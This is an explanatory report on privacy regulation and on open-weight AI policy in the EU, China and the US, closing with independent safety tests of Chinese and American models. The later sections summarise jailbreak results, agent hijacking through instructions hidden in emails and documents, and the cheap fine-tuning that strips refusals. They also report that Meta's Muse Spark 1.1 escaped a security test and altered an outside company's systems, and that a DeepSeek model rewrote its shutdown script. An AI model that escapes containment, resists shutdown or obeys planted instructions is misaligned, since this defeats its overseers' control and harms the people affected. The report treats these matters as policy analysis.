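In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked which companies supplied more than 27,000 popular websites with advertising, analytics and similar services. One week after the GDPR took effect, the sites used 15% fewer of these suppliers for EU visitors. They were more likely to drop small suppliers, so a standard measure of market concentration rose by 17%. Both changes had faded by the end of 2018, except in advertising, the category that regulators watched most closely.

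Peukert and colleagues found that concentration rose much less, by 1.7%, in their broader sample of websites. Google lost about 2.6% of the websites it served, but its market share rose by about 0.27 percentage points, from 29.7%, because its competitors lost more. Both studies found that the law, which many people expected to restrain the largest data companies, initially helped them against smaller rivals.

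The estimated effects on mobile apps are larger. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Rebecca Janssen and colleagues examined 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. They concluded that the GDPR caused about a third of available apps to leave and that the number of new apps fell by half in the quarters after it took effect. Using a model of how developers and users behave, they estimated that consumers' benefit from apps would eventually be about a third lower than without the law.

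The fall in new apps matters more for that estimate than the exit of existing ones. Many apps in the store had few users, but developers cannot tell in advance which new apps will become popular, so halving the number of new apps also removes some future successes. The estimate's main weakness is that the effect of a European law is difficult to isolate, because Google sells apps through one worldwide store and changes its own rules for developers. The model also does not count the value of better privacy.

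Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared investment in European and American technology start-ups. A 2018 version of their study found that the GDPR reduced the number of European deals by 17.6% and the average amount per deal by 39.6%, relative to American deals. In the published 2021 version, the effect was strongest for new ventures and for those that relied on data or sold to consumers. This study comes closest to showing that strict rules drove business away, but it covers a short period. If some investors moved their money from Europe to America, the comparison also counts that money twice, as a European loss and an American gain.

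Mert Demirer and colleagues estimated that the GDPR raised the cost of data for established European companies by about 20%. But Miguel Godinho de Matos and Idris Adjerid found that one company's customers gave consent more often after the GDPR, and that its sales rose because it could target its advertising better. Researchers can count missing apps and deals more easily than they can value the privacy people gain when companies collect less data, so the law's benefits are probably less well documented than its harms.

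### Ireland and its fellow regulators

Companies can still choose a jurisdiction inside the EU. Each member country has its own data protection authority, and a company that operates in several countries deals mainly with the authority in the country where it has its European headquarters. Google, Meta, Apple, Microsoft, TikTok and many others have theirs in Ireland. Low corporate taxes and an English-speaking workforce were probably bigger attractions than lenient privacy enforcement, and several of the companies arrived long before the GDPR.

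Ireland nevertheless had an incentive to be lenient. It receives jobs and tax revenue from these companies but has little over 1% of the EU's population, so almost everyone harmed by a privacy violation lives elsewhere. Open ship registries had a similar incentive when their ships sailed along other countries' coasts. The Irish authority also had innocent reasons for moving slowly, including limited staff, complicated new law and well-funded opponents.

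The GDPR lets the other countries intervene. The lead authority sends their authorities a draft decision, and they can object. If the authorities cannot agree, the European Data Protection Board, where they all have a vote, issues a ruling that the lead authority has to follow. The Board used this power several times to make Irish decisions stricter.

- In December 2020 Ireland proposed to fine WhatsApp between €30 million and €50 million for telling users too little about how it used their data. After the Board intervened in 2021, the fine was €225 million.
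- Ireland's draft decisions on Facebook and Instagram accepted Meta's argument that its contracts with users justified personalised advertising. The Board rejected it, and in January 2023 Ireland imposed fines of €390 million.
- Ireland planned to order Meta to stop sending Facebook users' data to the United States but not to fine it. The Board required a fine, which Ireland set at €1.2 billion in May 2023.

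The Board had also told Ireland to investigate Meta's practices more widely. Ireland challenged those instructions in court and lost in January 2025. Meanwhile, its decisions had become less controversial, and no other authority objected when it drafted fines of €310 million for LinkedIn in 2024 and €530 million for TikTok in 2025. This suggests that repeated correction had changed what Ireland proposed, although the Irish authority also had new leadership and more experience.

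Delay was harder for the other authorities to fix, because the Board could not correct a decision that Ireland had not yet drafted. In November 2025 the EU adopted a regulation on the procedure for cross-border cases. Authorities will normally have 12 months to investigate simple cases and 15 months for others, with up to 12 more months for complex ones. The lead authority must share its view of the main issues early, so that disagreements appear before it finishes. Complainants and companies get clearer rights to see the findings and respond. The procedure applies only from April 2027, so it has not yet sped up any case.

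American company law has no equivalent to this Board, because Congress replaces state law rather than correcting individual decisions. The other European authorities have a more regular role than Congress and a stronger motive to intervene, since their own citizens use the services that Ireland supervises.

### The EU reconsiders its rules

The Board can make a member country enforce the GDPR, but it cannot stop the EU from changing the law. In 2024 Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, wrote a report for the Commission on Europe's weak competitiveness. He listed the GDPR among the burdens on European technology companies, citing an estimate that it had raised their data costs by about 20%. On November 19, 2025, the Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Commission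 presented the package as saving €5 billion by 2029.

The most disputed change concerned the definition of personal data. The European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* explains that pseudonymised data would no longer count as personal for a company that had no means of identifying the people in it. Suppose a hospital replaces its patients' names with codes, keeps the list that links codes to names, and sends the coded records to an AI developer. The records would still be personal data for the hospital, but the developer could use them without following the GDPR. Companies could also rely on their "legitimate interest" to train AI on personal data, subject to conditions, instead of asking for consent.

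Some of the proposals would have helped users. The Commission wanted people to be able to refuse tracking once, in their browser settings, instead of answering a banner on every website. The European Parliament's summary, *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*, describes the amendments as "keeping intact the core of the GDPR".

The EU's data protection authorities opposed the new definition in a joint opinion on February 10, 2026, and Lexgo, a legal news site, describes it as a red line for them. Ten days later, a draft from the Council, where national governments negotiate, had dropped the definition, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. By May, the Council's draft had removed three of the Commission's four main GDPR reforms, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026).

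In June, Germany and Poland then led a group of governments large enough to block that draft. Privacy was only one reason for the delay. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus is going on summer break. Your rights are not* (2026), from a network of digital rights groups, reports that some companies and the governments backing them thought the compromise did too little to loosen the rules.

On October 21, 2026, the Council of the EU agreed on its position on the Digital Omnibus under Ireland's presidency. Its announcement, *Digital rulebook* (2026), presents the changes as simplification. *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (White, 2026) quotes an Irish minister as saying that the changes would "reduce compliance costs and boost competitiveness and innovation".

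The Council's text keeps the existing definition of personal data but makes AI training easier. As Rudl reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), companies could rely on their legitimate interest to train AI on personal data, even without replacing names with codes, though people could object. White adds that the text would allow some use of sensitive data for AI training under new safeguards. The governments rejected the browser setting and lengthened the list of cookies that need no consent. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position. Germany complained, among other things, that websites would have to wait four months before asking again about cookies, when it considered three enough.

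None of this is law yet. The European Parliament expects to agree on its own position in February 2027 and must then negotiate a final text with the Council. A joint draft from two of its committees in June 2026 largely preserved people's existing rights over their data and over automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). But members have since proposed more than 1,000 amendments on privacy. The campaign group noyb graded the amendments for its *Ranking* and found that the centre-right European People's Party, the Parliament's largest group, did most to weaken protection.

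EDRi calls the reform part of a "race-to-the-bottom dynamic" in which the EU weakens rights because other jurisdictions do. The reform's stated aim is competitiveness, which supports the claim that foreign competition is leading the EU to loosen its rules. Whether Europeans would be worse off is a separate question, as it was with Delaware's SB 21. Some of the changes would remove paperwork that protects nobody, while others would let companies use people's data in ways they now have to justify more carefully.

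The pressure to relax the rules has been strongest for AI training, as Bradford's distinction between customers and capital would suggest. A company has to serve European users in Europe, but it can train its models elsewhere. A government that wants those jobs and investments at home has a reason to relax the rules on training, even if no company would give up European customers over them.

The EU has been slow to act on that pressure. Delaware passed SB 21 less than two months after legislators introduced it, whereas EU governments took eleven months just to agree on their position on the GDPR amendments, and they dropped the most far-reaching amendment. A law that needs the agreement of the Parliament and a large majority of governments is difficult both to pass and to weaken.

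If the EU softens the GDPR, its influence abroad would probably fade unevenly. Companies that voluntarily gave Americans European protections could withdraw them by rewriting a policy. Brazil and other countries with their own laws would keep them until their legislatures changed them, but they would have less reason to stay strict for an adequacy decision.

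## What do governments require of those who release weights, and are they loosening the rules to compete?

The EU's AI Act of 2024 is the only major law with an express rule for developers who publish their weights. China's binding rules mostly cover services rather than downloadable models, and the American federal government relies on a voluntary review for companies. The table compares the main rules as of early December 2026. Some apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of compute, the number of calculations used in training.

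| Rule | Does it cover a weight release? | Main requirements | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, most general-purpose models | Yes, with an exemption from some duties | A copyright policy and a public summary of the training data | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Yes, with no exemption | Testing, risk reduction, incident reports and security | The same fines |
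| China's 2023 measures on generative AI | Only if someone offers the model to the public in China | Content control and respect for users' rights, among others | Binding |
| China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | Yes | Safe practice in developing, deploying and using models | Guidance |
| China's draft export controls | Yes, for listed technologies | A licence, which would be automatic for open-source releases | Draft |
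| US federal review | Apparently not | Government review before release | Voluntary |
| California's SB 53 | Yes, above 10²⁶ operations | A report on each new model and, from large developers, a published safety framework | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes, for the largest developers | Duties similar to California's | Takes effect in January 2027 |

### Europe's exemption for open models

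Under the AI Act, the developer of a general-purpose model normally has to write technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. A developer is exempt if it publishes the weights under a free licence, along with information about the model's architecture and use. It still has to have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of its training data.

The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, meaning those capable enough to cause harm on a large scale. The Act presumes such a risk when training took more than 10²⁵ operations (Gomes, 2026, *The Open-Weight Paradox*). The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as having systemic risk. A voluntary Code of Practice shows developers how to comply. Companies that sign it must write a safety framework before they release a model, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's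 *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The Code stresses safeguards and documentation before release because open models are hard to monitor afterwards (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025, *Beyond the Binary*).

Whether a leading open model reaches the threshold depends on how its developers train it. Training compute is commonly estimated at six operations per active parameter for each token, or piece of a word, in the training data. DeepSeek V3 has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold. DeepSeek V3, which pushed other companies towards open releases, would therefore have avoided the strict duties unless the Commission had designated it. Newer models are larger. The Wire China reports that Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters in total, though only the active ones count in this estimate.

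Gomes points to a second gap, in the rules for people who modify a model. They take on a developer's duties only if the change is significant, and the Commission's guidelines judge this mainly by how much computing the change took. Removing a model's refusals takes very little computing, so the Act's rules on models don't cover the most dangerous modifications, although other laws may apply to what people do with the modified model.

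An open release can also reduce what European rules expect of other developers. METR (2025), a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, published a sample safety framework based mainly on the Code. Under this framework, developers need not protect a model's unreleased weights if a more capable open model is already available. The exception makes sense because a thief gains little by stealing a model weaker than one they can download. But it also means that a foreign developer can lower a European security requirement by releasing a more capable open model.

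Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, fine their developers and order them to withdraw a model from the market. Existing copies of an open model would keep working after a withdrawal, so the Commission can do the most good before the weights are released.

### Formal and informal control in China

China's 2023 measures apply to companies that offer generative AI services to the public in China, whether the underlying model is open or closed. Özcan and colleagues note that the measures focus more on familiar concerns, such as content control and intellectual property, than on testing advanced models for unexpected behaviour. A company that only published weights would not be offering such a service, though most Chinese developers also run one.

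TC260, a national standards committee, addressed open models more directly in September 2026. Its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) warns that people can remove, weaken or bypass an open model's safety mechanisms, and that nobody can update every copy to fix a flaw. An official interviewed in 央视新闻's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a Chinese state media report, said that regular professional testing of safety guardrails was still lacking. A researcher in the same report described a system that combines companies' own assessments with outside verification and spot checks by regulators.

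The framework is not law. The legal scholar Wen Yuheng says in a Chinese television interview that regulators can still use it as a standard when they supervise companies (transcript in 华侨网, *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！*, 2026). The interviewer says it also sets out forbidden conduct for people who download and use open models.

Beijing has more power over the release of weights than its written rules suggest. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, writes that the government can stop a Chinese company from publishing weights by legal or other means. Because it allowed the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3, he concludes that officials did not see an unacceptable risk in them. Chinese developers therefore have to consider what officials will tolerate as well as what the law requires, and outsiders cannot easily tell when officials become more or less tolerant.

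On November 3, 2026, an official of China's state planning agency said the government was speeding up AI legislation and would set safety standards for a model's whole life cycle, according to the Chinese news report *中国给AI装上“安全阀* (凤凰网, 2026). Developers would have to disclose risks, incidents and vulnerabilities. The official also promised transition periods and regulatory sandboxes, where companies can experiment under supervision, and said China would keep encouraging open development.

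### The American gap

In 2026, the US government began reviewing leading AI models before their release. The programme is secretive, but MacCarthy (2026) reports in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that it apparently leaves out both American and Chinese open models. He attributes this partly to a campaign by the chipmaker Nvidia and a new lobby group, the Little Tech Association. They were mainly trying to prevent restrictions on Chinese open models. Some officials had proposed these restrictions in retaliation for alleged distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers.

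MacCarthy calls the review voluntary in name only, because the government can threaten export controls against companies that refuse. It had already used such controls in June 2026 to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's most advanced models, and Anthropic switched the models off for everyone because it could not check users' nationality, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). The threat is weaker against open models, since American export law generally does not cover information that anyone can freely obtain.

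Leaving open models out of government review gives developers a reason to release a model's weights, even though they can't reverse that release. Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 escaped a security test because of a misconfiguration and altered an outside company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, and MacCarthy objects that the new model would then avoid a review that Muse Spark 1.1 would face.

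California and New York laws fill part of the gap. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models, open or closed, that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Developers must publish a report when they release such a model and tell the state about serious safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and follow it. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027.

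California's threshold is ten times as high as the EU's. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, lists Alibaba's Qwen3-Max as the Chinese model with the most training compute in 2025, at 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations. That is above the EU's threshold but less than a sixth of California's. So, at least until recently, the state laws probably applied to American developers but not to their main foreign competitors in open models. Companies complain most about unequal rules in this situation, although the laws impose only light duties.

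### Which way have the rules moved?

The next table lists the main changes and proposals since the start of 2025. It separates rules for weight releases from other AI rules because several well-known cases of deregulation did not affect open models.

| Change | Effect on rules for weight releases | Did officials cite foreign rivals? |
|---|---|---|
| US revokes the 2023 order on AI safety (January 2025) | Fell | Yes, in the name of American leadership |
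| US drops its export rule on weights (May 2025) | None, as the rule exempted published weights | Indirectly, by citing American innovation |
| US proposal to bar state AI rules for ten years (2025) | Would have fallen, but Congress did not pass it | Yes, China |
| US policy of promoting open models (July 2025) | None, but open models gain support | Yes |
| California and New York pass their laws (2025) | Rose | Not as a main reason |
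| US begins its voluntary review (2026) | None, though closed models face more scrutiny | It has not explained the exclusion of open models |
| EU postpones duties for high-risk uses (July 2026) | None | Yes, as a matter of competitiveness |
| EU starts enforcing its rules on general-purpose models (August 2026) | Rose | No, it followed the original timetable |
| China issues Framework 3.0 (September 2026) | Rose, as guidance | Not as a main reason |
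| China drafts export controls on AI (October 2026) | Would rise | Yes, as a precedent for having controls |

Only the first of these changes eased a duty already in force for open models. President Biden's 2023 order had required developers to report their safety tests to the government if a model took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. The revocation probably changed little for open models at the time, because Meta's Llama 3.1, the largest well-known open model of 2024, took about 4 × 10²⁵ operations by the rule of thumb above, less than half the order's threshold.

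In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule requiring licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models. The rule exempted published weights and closed models less powerful than the best open one. The Trump administration dropped it in May, before companies had to comply. This removed a control on closed models but did not make anyone freer to publish weights.

American officials have nevertheless been explicit about the competition. At a 2025 summit in Paris, Vice President JD Vance warned that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry" (quoted in Abiri, 2025, *Mutually Assured Deregulation*). Supporters of the ten-year ban on state rules said the United States would lose the AI race to China without it. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House argued that open models have geostrategic value because they could become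 global standards, and promised a supportive environment for American ones.

This rivalry may have its strongest effect by preventing new rules. A government that fears foreign competition can decline to regulate, as the federal government has done with open models, and that choice would not show up in a count of repealed rules. However, other motives would lead to the same inaction. Some officials believe that open models make AI safer or more competitive, and Nvidia gains when more people run models on its chips.

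In December 2023, while the EU's AI Act was still a draft, President Emmanuel Macron of France, where Mistral is based, warned that Europe risked regulating things it would no longer produce. The final Act included the open-source exemption but kept binding duties for the most capable models. In February 2025 the European Commission withdrew a proposed AI liability directive, saying it saw no prospect of agreement.

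The EU's 2026 delay applies to its rules for AI systems in sensitive uses such as hiring and credit scoring, which will now take effect in December 2027 or August 2028. The Commission argued that companies still lacked the necessary technical standards, and presented the delay as part of its drive for competitiveness. The delay did not postpone the duties of developers who release general-purpose models. So foreign competition seems to have weakened the EU's overall commitment to strict AI rules, but so far it has not changed what the EU requires of those who publish weights.

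### Why Beijing is tightening

China has moved towards more control, although it has much to gain from open models. According to Luong, wide adoption of Chinese models abroad helps Chinese companies improve them, and open research lets these companies share advances despite American limits on chips. Three provinces and regions have offered to cut cloud providers' power bills by up to half, and the state subsidises access to existing models. Beijing competes partly through these subsidies, which don't require it to lower any safety standard.

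China's draft export controls would add 23 AI technologies to a national list. The Ministry of Commerce took public comments until November 15, and companies already have to register before they sell or license the listed technologies abroad (商务部, 2026). According to state news agency Xinhua's *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026), the draft would ban exports of technology that uses AI to generate malicious code and require a licence for exports of technology that uses AI to find software vulnerabilities. The ban would also cover the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).

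Under the draft, the ministry would approve open-source releases almost immediately, and the controls would not cover technology that is already public. But the draft would still establish that publishing can be an export that needs permission. The ministry could later make approval harder to get without first having to claim the power to require it.

The ministry's spokesperson gave two reasons for the draft. The first was that other major economies already control AI exports, which shows that a rival's example can also make rules stricter. The second was that criminals or hostile groups could use some of the technology to attack China's own infrastructure and government systems. This fits the theory that governments are stricter when more of the harm falls at home.

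But rules that protect a technological lead do not necessarily prevent misuse. The draft would not cover foreigners who use a restricted Chinese model through an app or programming interface, which suggests that the ministry cares at least as much about who possesses the technology as about what people do with it. Earlier in 2026, the ministry talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the most advanced open and closed models, according to The Straits Times. Two people familiar with the talks said officials were deeply worried that the US government might use Anthropic's Mythos model against Chinese interests.

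Webster expects that a growing threat of cyberattacks could lead Beijing to restrict open releases. He thinks political dissent is less likely to do so, because the state already monitors the platforms dissidents would need to reach people, and the best models can require millions of dollars' worth of hardware. Developers are also preparing for limits. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports that DeepSeek now has its own conditions for opening weights.

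### Do developers move to escape the rules?

There is no clear case of an open-model developer moving abroad to escape safety rules. Shipowners and American companies could change jurisdictions with little more than paperwork, but a model developer would gain little by moving. The EU's AI Act applies to anyone who supplies a model in the EU, and China's 2023 measures apply to services for people in China. A French developer that moved to California would still have to comply with the AI Act to release its models in France.

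Threats to leave have come to little so far. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might leave the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, but within days he said it had no plans to do so. Meta went further, though it did not relocate. Its licences for Llama 3.2 and Llama 4 barred companies based in the EU from using the multimodal models, which process images as well as text. Meta blamed unpredictable European regulation, and its main dispute with regulators at the time was over training on personal data.

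Export controls give companies a better reason to move, because the controls depend on where the technology comes from. The actual cases involve China. Manus, which makes AI agents, was founded in China and moved to Singapore, and Meta agreed to buy it for $2 billion. In April 2026 China's state planning agency ordered Meta to undo the purchase. The Straits Times reported that Chinese authorities also investigated whether Manus and other start-ups that had moved abroad had broken export control laws.

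Manus probably wanted foreign investors and customers more than freedom from safety rules, so its move is weak evidence of regulatory arbitrage. Beijing's response matters more. The Commerce Ministry's interim rules require companies to register when ownership or control of a listed technology passes from a Chinese party to a foreign one. Liberia could not have used such a rule to keep a shipowner from leaving. A government that can keep its developers from leaving has less need to please them, which weakens one of the main causes of a race to the bottom.

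Users can leave much more easily, as Hugging Face showed when it switched to a Chinese model. The argument that strict rules backfire therefore has to be mainly about users who switch.

### Do strict rules hand the market to laxer rivals?

If a country makes its developers test open models more thoroughly and hold back dangerous ones, its models arrive later, cost more to make or refuse more requests. Users then switch to foreign models. If those have weaker safeguards, the country loses business without becoming safer, and may become less safe.

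Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, expects tight limits on open models to push people towards unauthorised tools, foreign cloud services and suppliers outside Western regulation, all of which are harder to supervise. He cites a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using forbidden AI tools. He also cites a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips. These examples show that people evade restrictions, but not that the evasion outweighs the restrictions' benefits.

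Some countries would lose more than others. Gomes cites research that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the specialised chips that AI needs. Countries without these chips cannot train a leading model, so an open model may be their only way to run one under their own control.

Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, responds to a related national security argument that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. He calls this view the "Regulation Sacrifice", identifies three promises behind it, and rejects each one.

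1. Deregulation will give the country a lasting lead. Abiri replies that AI capabilities spread too fast for this. The performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months.
2. Deregulation speeds up innovation. He replies that clear rules reduce uncertainty, that investment often flows to regulated markets, and that environmental standards helped create the electric carmakers Tesla and BYD.
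3. Winning the race makes the country safer. He replies that weaker oversight would make cyberattacks and disinformation easier in the near term, spread the ability to make biological weapons later on, and eventually lead countries to deploy AI that they can't control.

His first reply is a good answer to anyone who would give up safety for a permanent lead, but it also supports the argument that strict rules backfire. If rivals catch up within months, a dangerous capability that one country holds back will soon be available in another country's open model. The second reply is weaker. The studies of the GDPR found fewer new apps and start-up investments after it took effect, at least for a while, so a strict law can do real harm even if a better one would have done less.

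The third reply is the strongest, because countries that deregulate expose themselves to the resulting harm. But it supports strict rules only if all countries adopt them together, as in the worked example of two governments.

How much one country can achieve alone depends on whose models lead. A strict Chinese rule could delay attackers' access to the most capable open model by roughly three months, the lead Raschka estimated. A strict American rule would delay it very little, because attackers could use the better Chinese model. Rules in either country could still protect people from hijacked agents and accidents, since those harms depend on the model someone uses.

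MacCarthy argues that safety rules for open models can still be useful even though people can strip out the safeguards, since fine-tuning can remove them from closed models too. Gomes reports that researchers compromised OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through the company's own fine-tuning service, using ten training examples and spending less than $0.20. This narrows the difference between open and closed models but doesn't remove it, because OpenAI could monitor that service or shut it down.

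### Bargains, reviews and bans

Americans who want their country to compete with Chinese open models disagree about what to ask of developers in return for government help. Leading AI companies want protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against security threats, including the theft and distillation of their models. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes that Congress grant this protection to companies that promise to release capable open models on a regular schedule, provided that the models first pass independent risk evaluations.

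This proposal avoids the usual problem with strict rules, because companies would accept the evaluations in exchange for something they want. It also addresses one reason developers choose Chinese models, which is that American open releases are too irregular to plan around. Its main risk is that a fixed schedule would create pressure to pass each model on time. The evaluators would need the power to delay a release, and Congress would have to resist companies' complaints that the delay was helping China.

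MacCarthy would instead require every model on the American market, open or closed, American or foreign, to pass the same review, and would ban those that fail. He accepts that some people would still obtain banned weights, but compares them to other illegal goods, which ordinary companies avoid. He also thinks excluding open models gives up leverage, since access to the American market would give China a reason to cooperate on safety.

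The officials who suggested restricting only Chinese models wanted to punish alleged distillation, a commercial grievance that has little to do with whether a model is safe. A ban on those grounds would shield American developers from competition without giving anyone a reason to improve safeguards, because a Chinese developer could not get the ban lifted by making its model safer.

Some of the most similar proposals, from Europe and China, make openness depend on risk. Özcan and colleagues, who work at a Brussels think tank, want developers to open a model only as far as they can demonstrate that it is safe. At a roundtable in May 2026, Chinese legal experts proposed a simple filing for basic open-source tools and a security review for more advanced ones. They would bar the most sensitive models from public release or restrict them to use within China. The Straits Times found this plan in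 a summary in an official journal of China's Supreme People's Court. A model restricted to domestic use could still be dangerous, and other countries would have no way to check it.

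## How strong are the safeguards on open models from different countries?

Independent tests show that the leading Chinese open models help with hacking and answer sensitive biology questions more readily than the leading closed American models. Whether Chinese developers take less care than American ones is much less clear, because testers have mostly compared Chinese models that anyone can download with American models protected by their developers' filters.

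### What GLM-5.2 refused

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the US Commerce Department, has published some of the most detailed results. It published its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) in July, three weeks after Z.ai released the model, which was probably the most capable open model at the time.

CAISI wrote 30 openly malicious requests for help with cyberattacks, and GLM-5.2 refused most of them. The testers then tried 30 public jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals, and kept the one that worked best on each model. GLM-5.2 still refused most requests, and the jailbreak often made its answers less detailed.

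The result was very different when CAISI gave GLM-5.2 practical work from ExploitBench, a set of tasks in which a model tries to turn known flaws in part of Google's Chrome browser into working attacks. CAISI ran ten of the tasks, allowed up to 300 messages for each, and counted how many messages passed before the model or a filter stopped the work. GLM-5.2 never refused. Ten tasks is a small sample, and a model that refused a quarter of such tasks would still have about a 6% chance of refusing none of the ten. But other testers have seen the same behaviour.

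CAISI's explanation is that GLM-5.2's safeguards respond to openly malicious wording, which the exploit tasks lacked. Security researchers also build exploits to prove that a flaw is serious, so a model that refused all such work would hinder them too. Hugging Face, for example, used GLM-5.2 to investigate the break-in at its own systems. OpenAI and Anthropic handle this problem by requiring organisations to register before using the models that are best at exploiting flaws, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026), an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Z.ai cannot require this of people who run its models from downloaded weights.

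CAISI measured how often each model answered sensitive biology questions and how much relevant detail it gave. GLM-5.2 answered less often than the other Chinese models but much more often than the American ones. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so the test measures how readily the models help, not how dangerous that help would be.

GLM-5.2 did best at resisting agent hijacking. CAISI had it work as an agent in a simulated office and hid an attacker's instructions in emails, calendar entries and documents. None of 31 publicly available attacks ever succeeded. CAISI also used software to search for attacks tailored to each model, and GLM-5.2 appeared to withstand more of these attacks than other open models, though fewer than closed American models.

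The model was stronger on the safeguard that protects its own users than on those that protect other people. We would expect this if developers mainly build the safeguards that customers want, but a single model is little evidence that they do.

### Tests of other Chinese models

DeepSeek's models did much worse a year earlier. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (2025), a summary from NIST, CAISI's parent institute, covers three DeepSeek models and four American ones. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents based on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as agents based on leading American models to follow an attacker's hidden instructions. In a simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login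 details.

Two other CAISI reports contain no results on refusals or hijacking. In late 2025 CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking for capabilities and political censorship, and in spring 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro for capabilities and cost.

CAISI and its UK counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI), then tested Kimi K3 and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* on July 23, 2026, a few days before Moonshot released the weights. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits or carry out a simulated attack on a company's network. The assessment mainly measured capability, so the testers had switched off the American models' filters. It therefore shows that Kimi K3's safeguards were weak on these tasks, but not how much weaker they were than other models' safeguards.

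According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* (2026), GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks that the non-profit SaferAI gave it in offensive hacking or dual-use biology (research that could serve either medicine or weapons). Anthropic's closed model Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it.

SaferAI found no refusals, which seems to conflict with CAISI's finding that GLM-5.2 refused most malicious requests. The most likely explanation is that SaferAI's tasks, like ExploitBench, had no stated harmful purpose. A single refusal rate can be misleading because it depends heavily on how testers word the requests.

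### Country or openness?

Most of these comparisons test a Chinese open model against American closed ones, so they cannot show whether the difference in safeguards comes from the country or from openness. Testers who want the strongest model from each country will find this pairing hard to avoid, because the leading open models are Chinese. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concludes that the United States lacks an open alternative that can compete on price and performance.

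CAISI also ran its safeguard tests under different conditions for different models. It reached the American models through cloud services with their system-level safeguards on, including filters for particular subjects. It downloaded GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 and ran them on its own servers without filters. The results realistically show what an attacker can get, but they are a poor way to compare how carefully the developers trained their models, because the American models had an extra layer of protection. CAISI warns that Z.ai's own service might produce different results.

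A provider's guardrails can greatly change a model's behavior. In November 2026, Concordia AI, Z.ai's partner on its risk framework, tested a DeepSeek model with and without the provider's guardrails. The model tried to rewrite the script for shutting it down in 40% of tests without guardrails and 12% with them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). Resisting shutdown is a different problem from helping a criminal, so the same ratio may not apply to misuse. Still, someone who tested only DeepSeek's service with guardrails would underestimate how often the bare weights resist shutdown.

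Commentators still often treat the results as a judgement on China. Hedlin links to CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 when he warns that China may spread "more dangerous models" worldwide. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026), an opinion piece by a former State Department official, proposes common standards for jailbreaks, hijacking and political bias. It predicts that no Chinese model would come close to meeting them. American open models might fail some of them too.

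Politics also affects which models governments test. In its AI Action Plan, the White House told CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models, and Just Security counts five CAISI reports on them since January 2025. When the DeepSeek results came out, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said they showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". In Britain, AISI had published only on American systems until 2026, and Kimi K3 was the first Chinese model it assessed individually.

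A political motive for testing does not make the measurements wrong, and groups outside the US government have also found that closed American models do well. *A Safety Report* (2026), led by researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai, gives its two highest average scores on standard safety tests to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 (91.59%) and Google's Gemini 3 Pro (88.06%). Closed models can still be easy to misuse. The Next Web reports that the non-profit FAR.AI found hundreds of jailbreaks that worked across many kinds of request in Gemini 3.1 Pro and in Grok 4.5, from Elon Musk's xAI.

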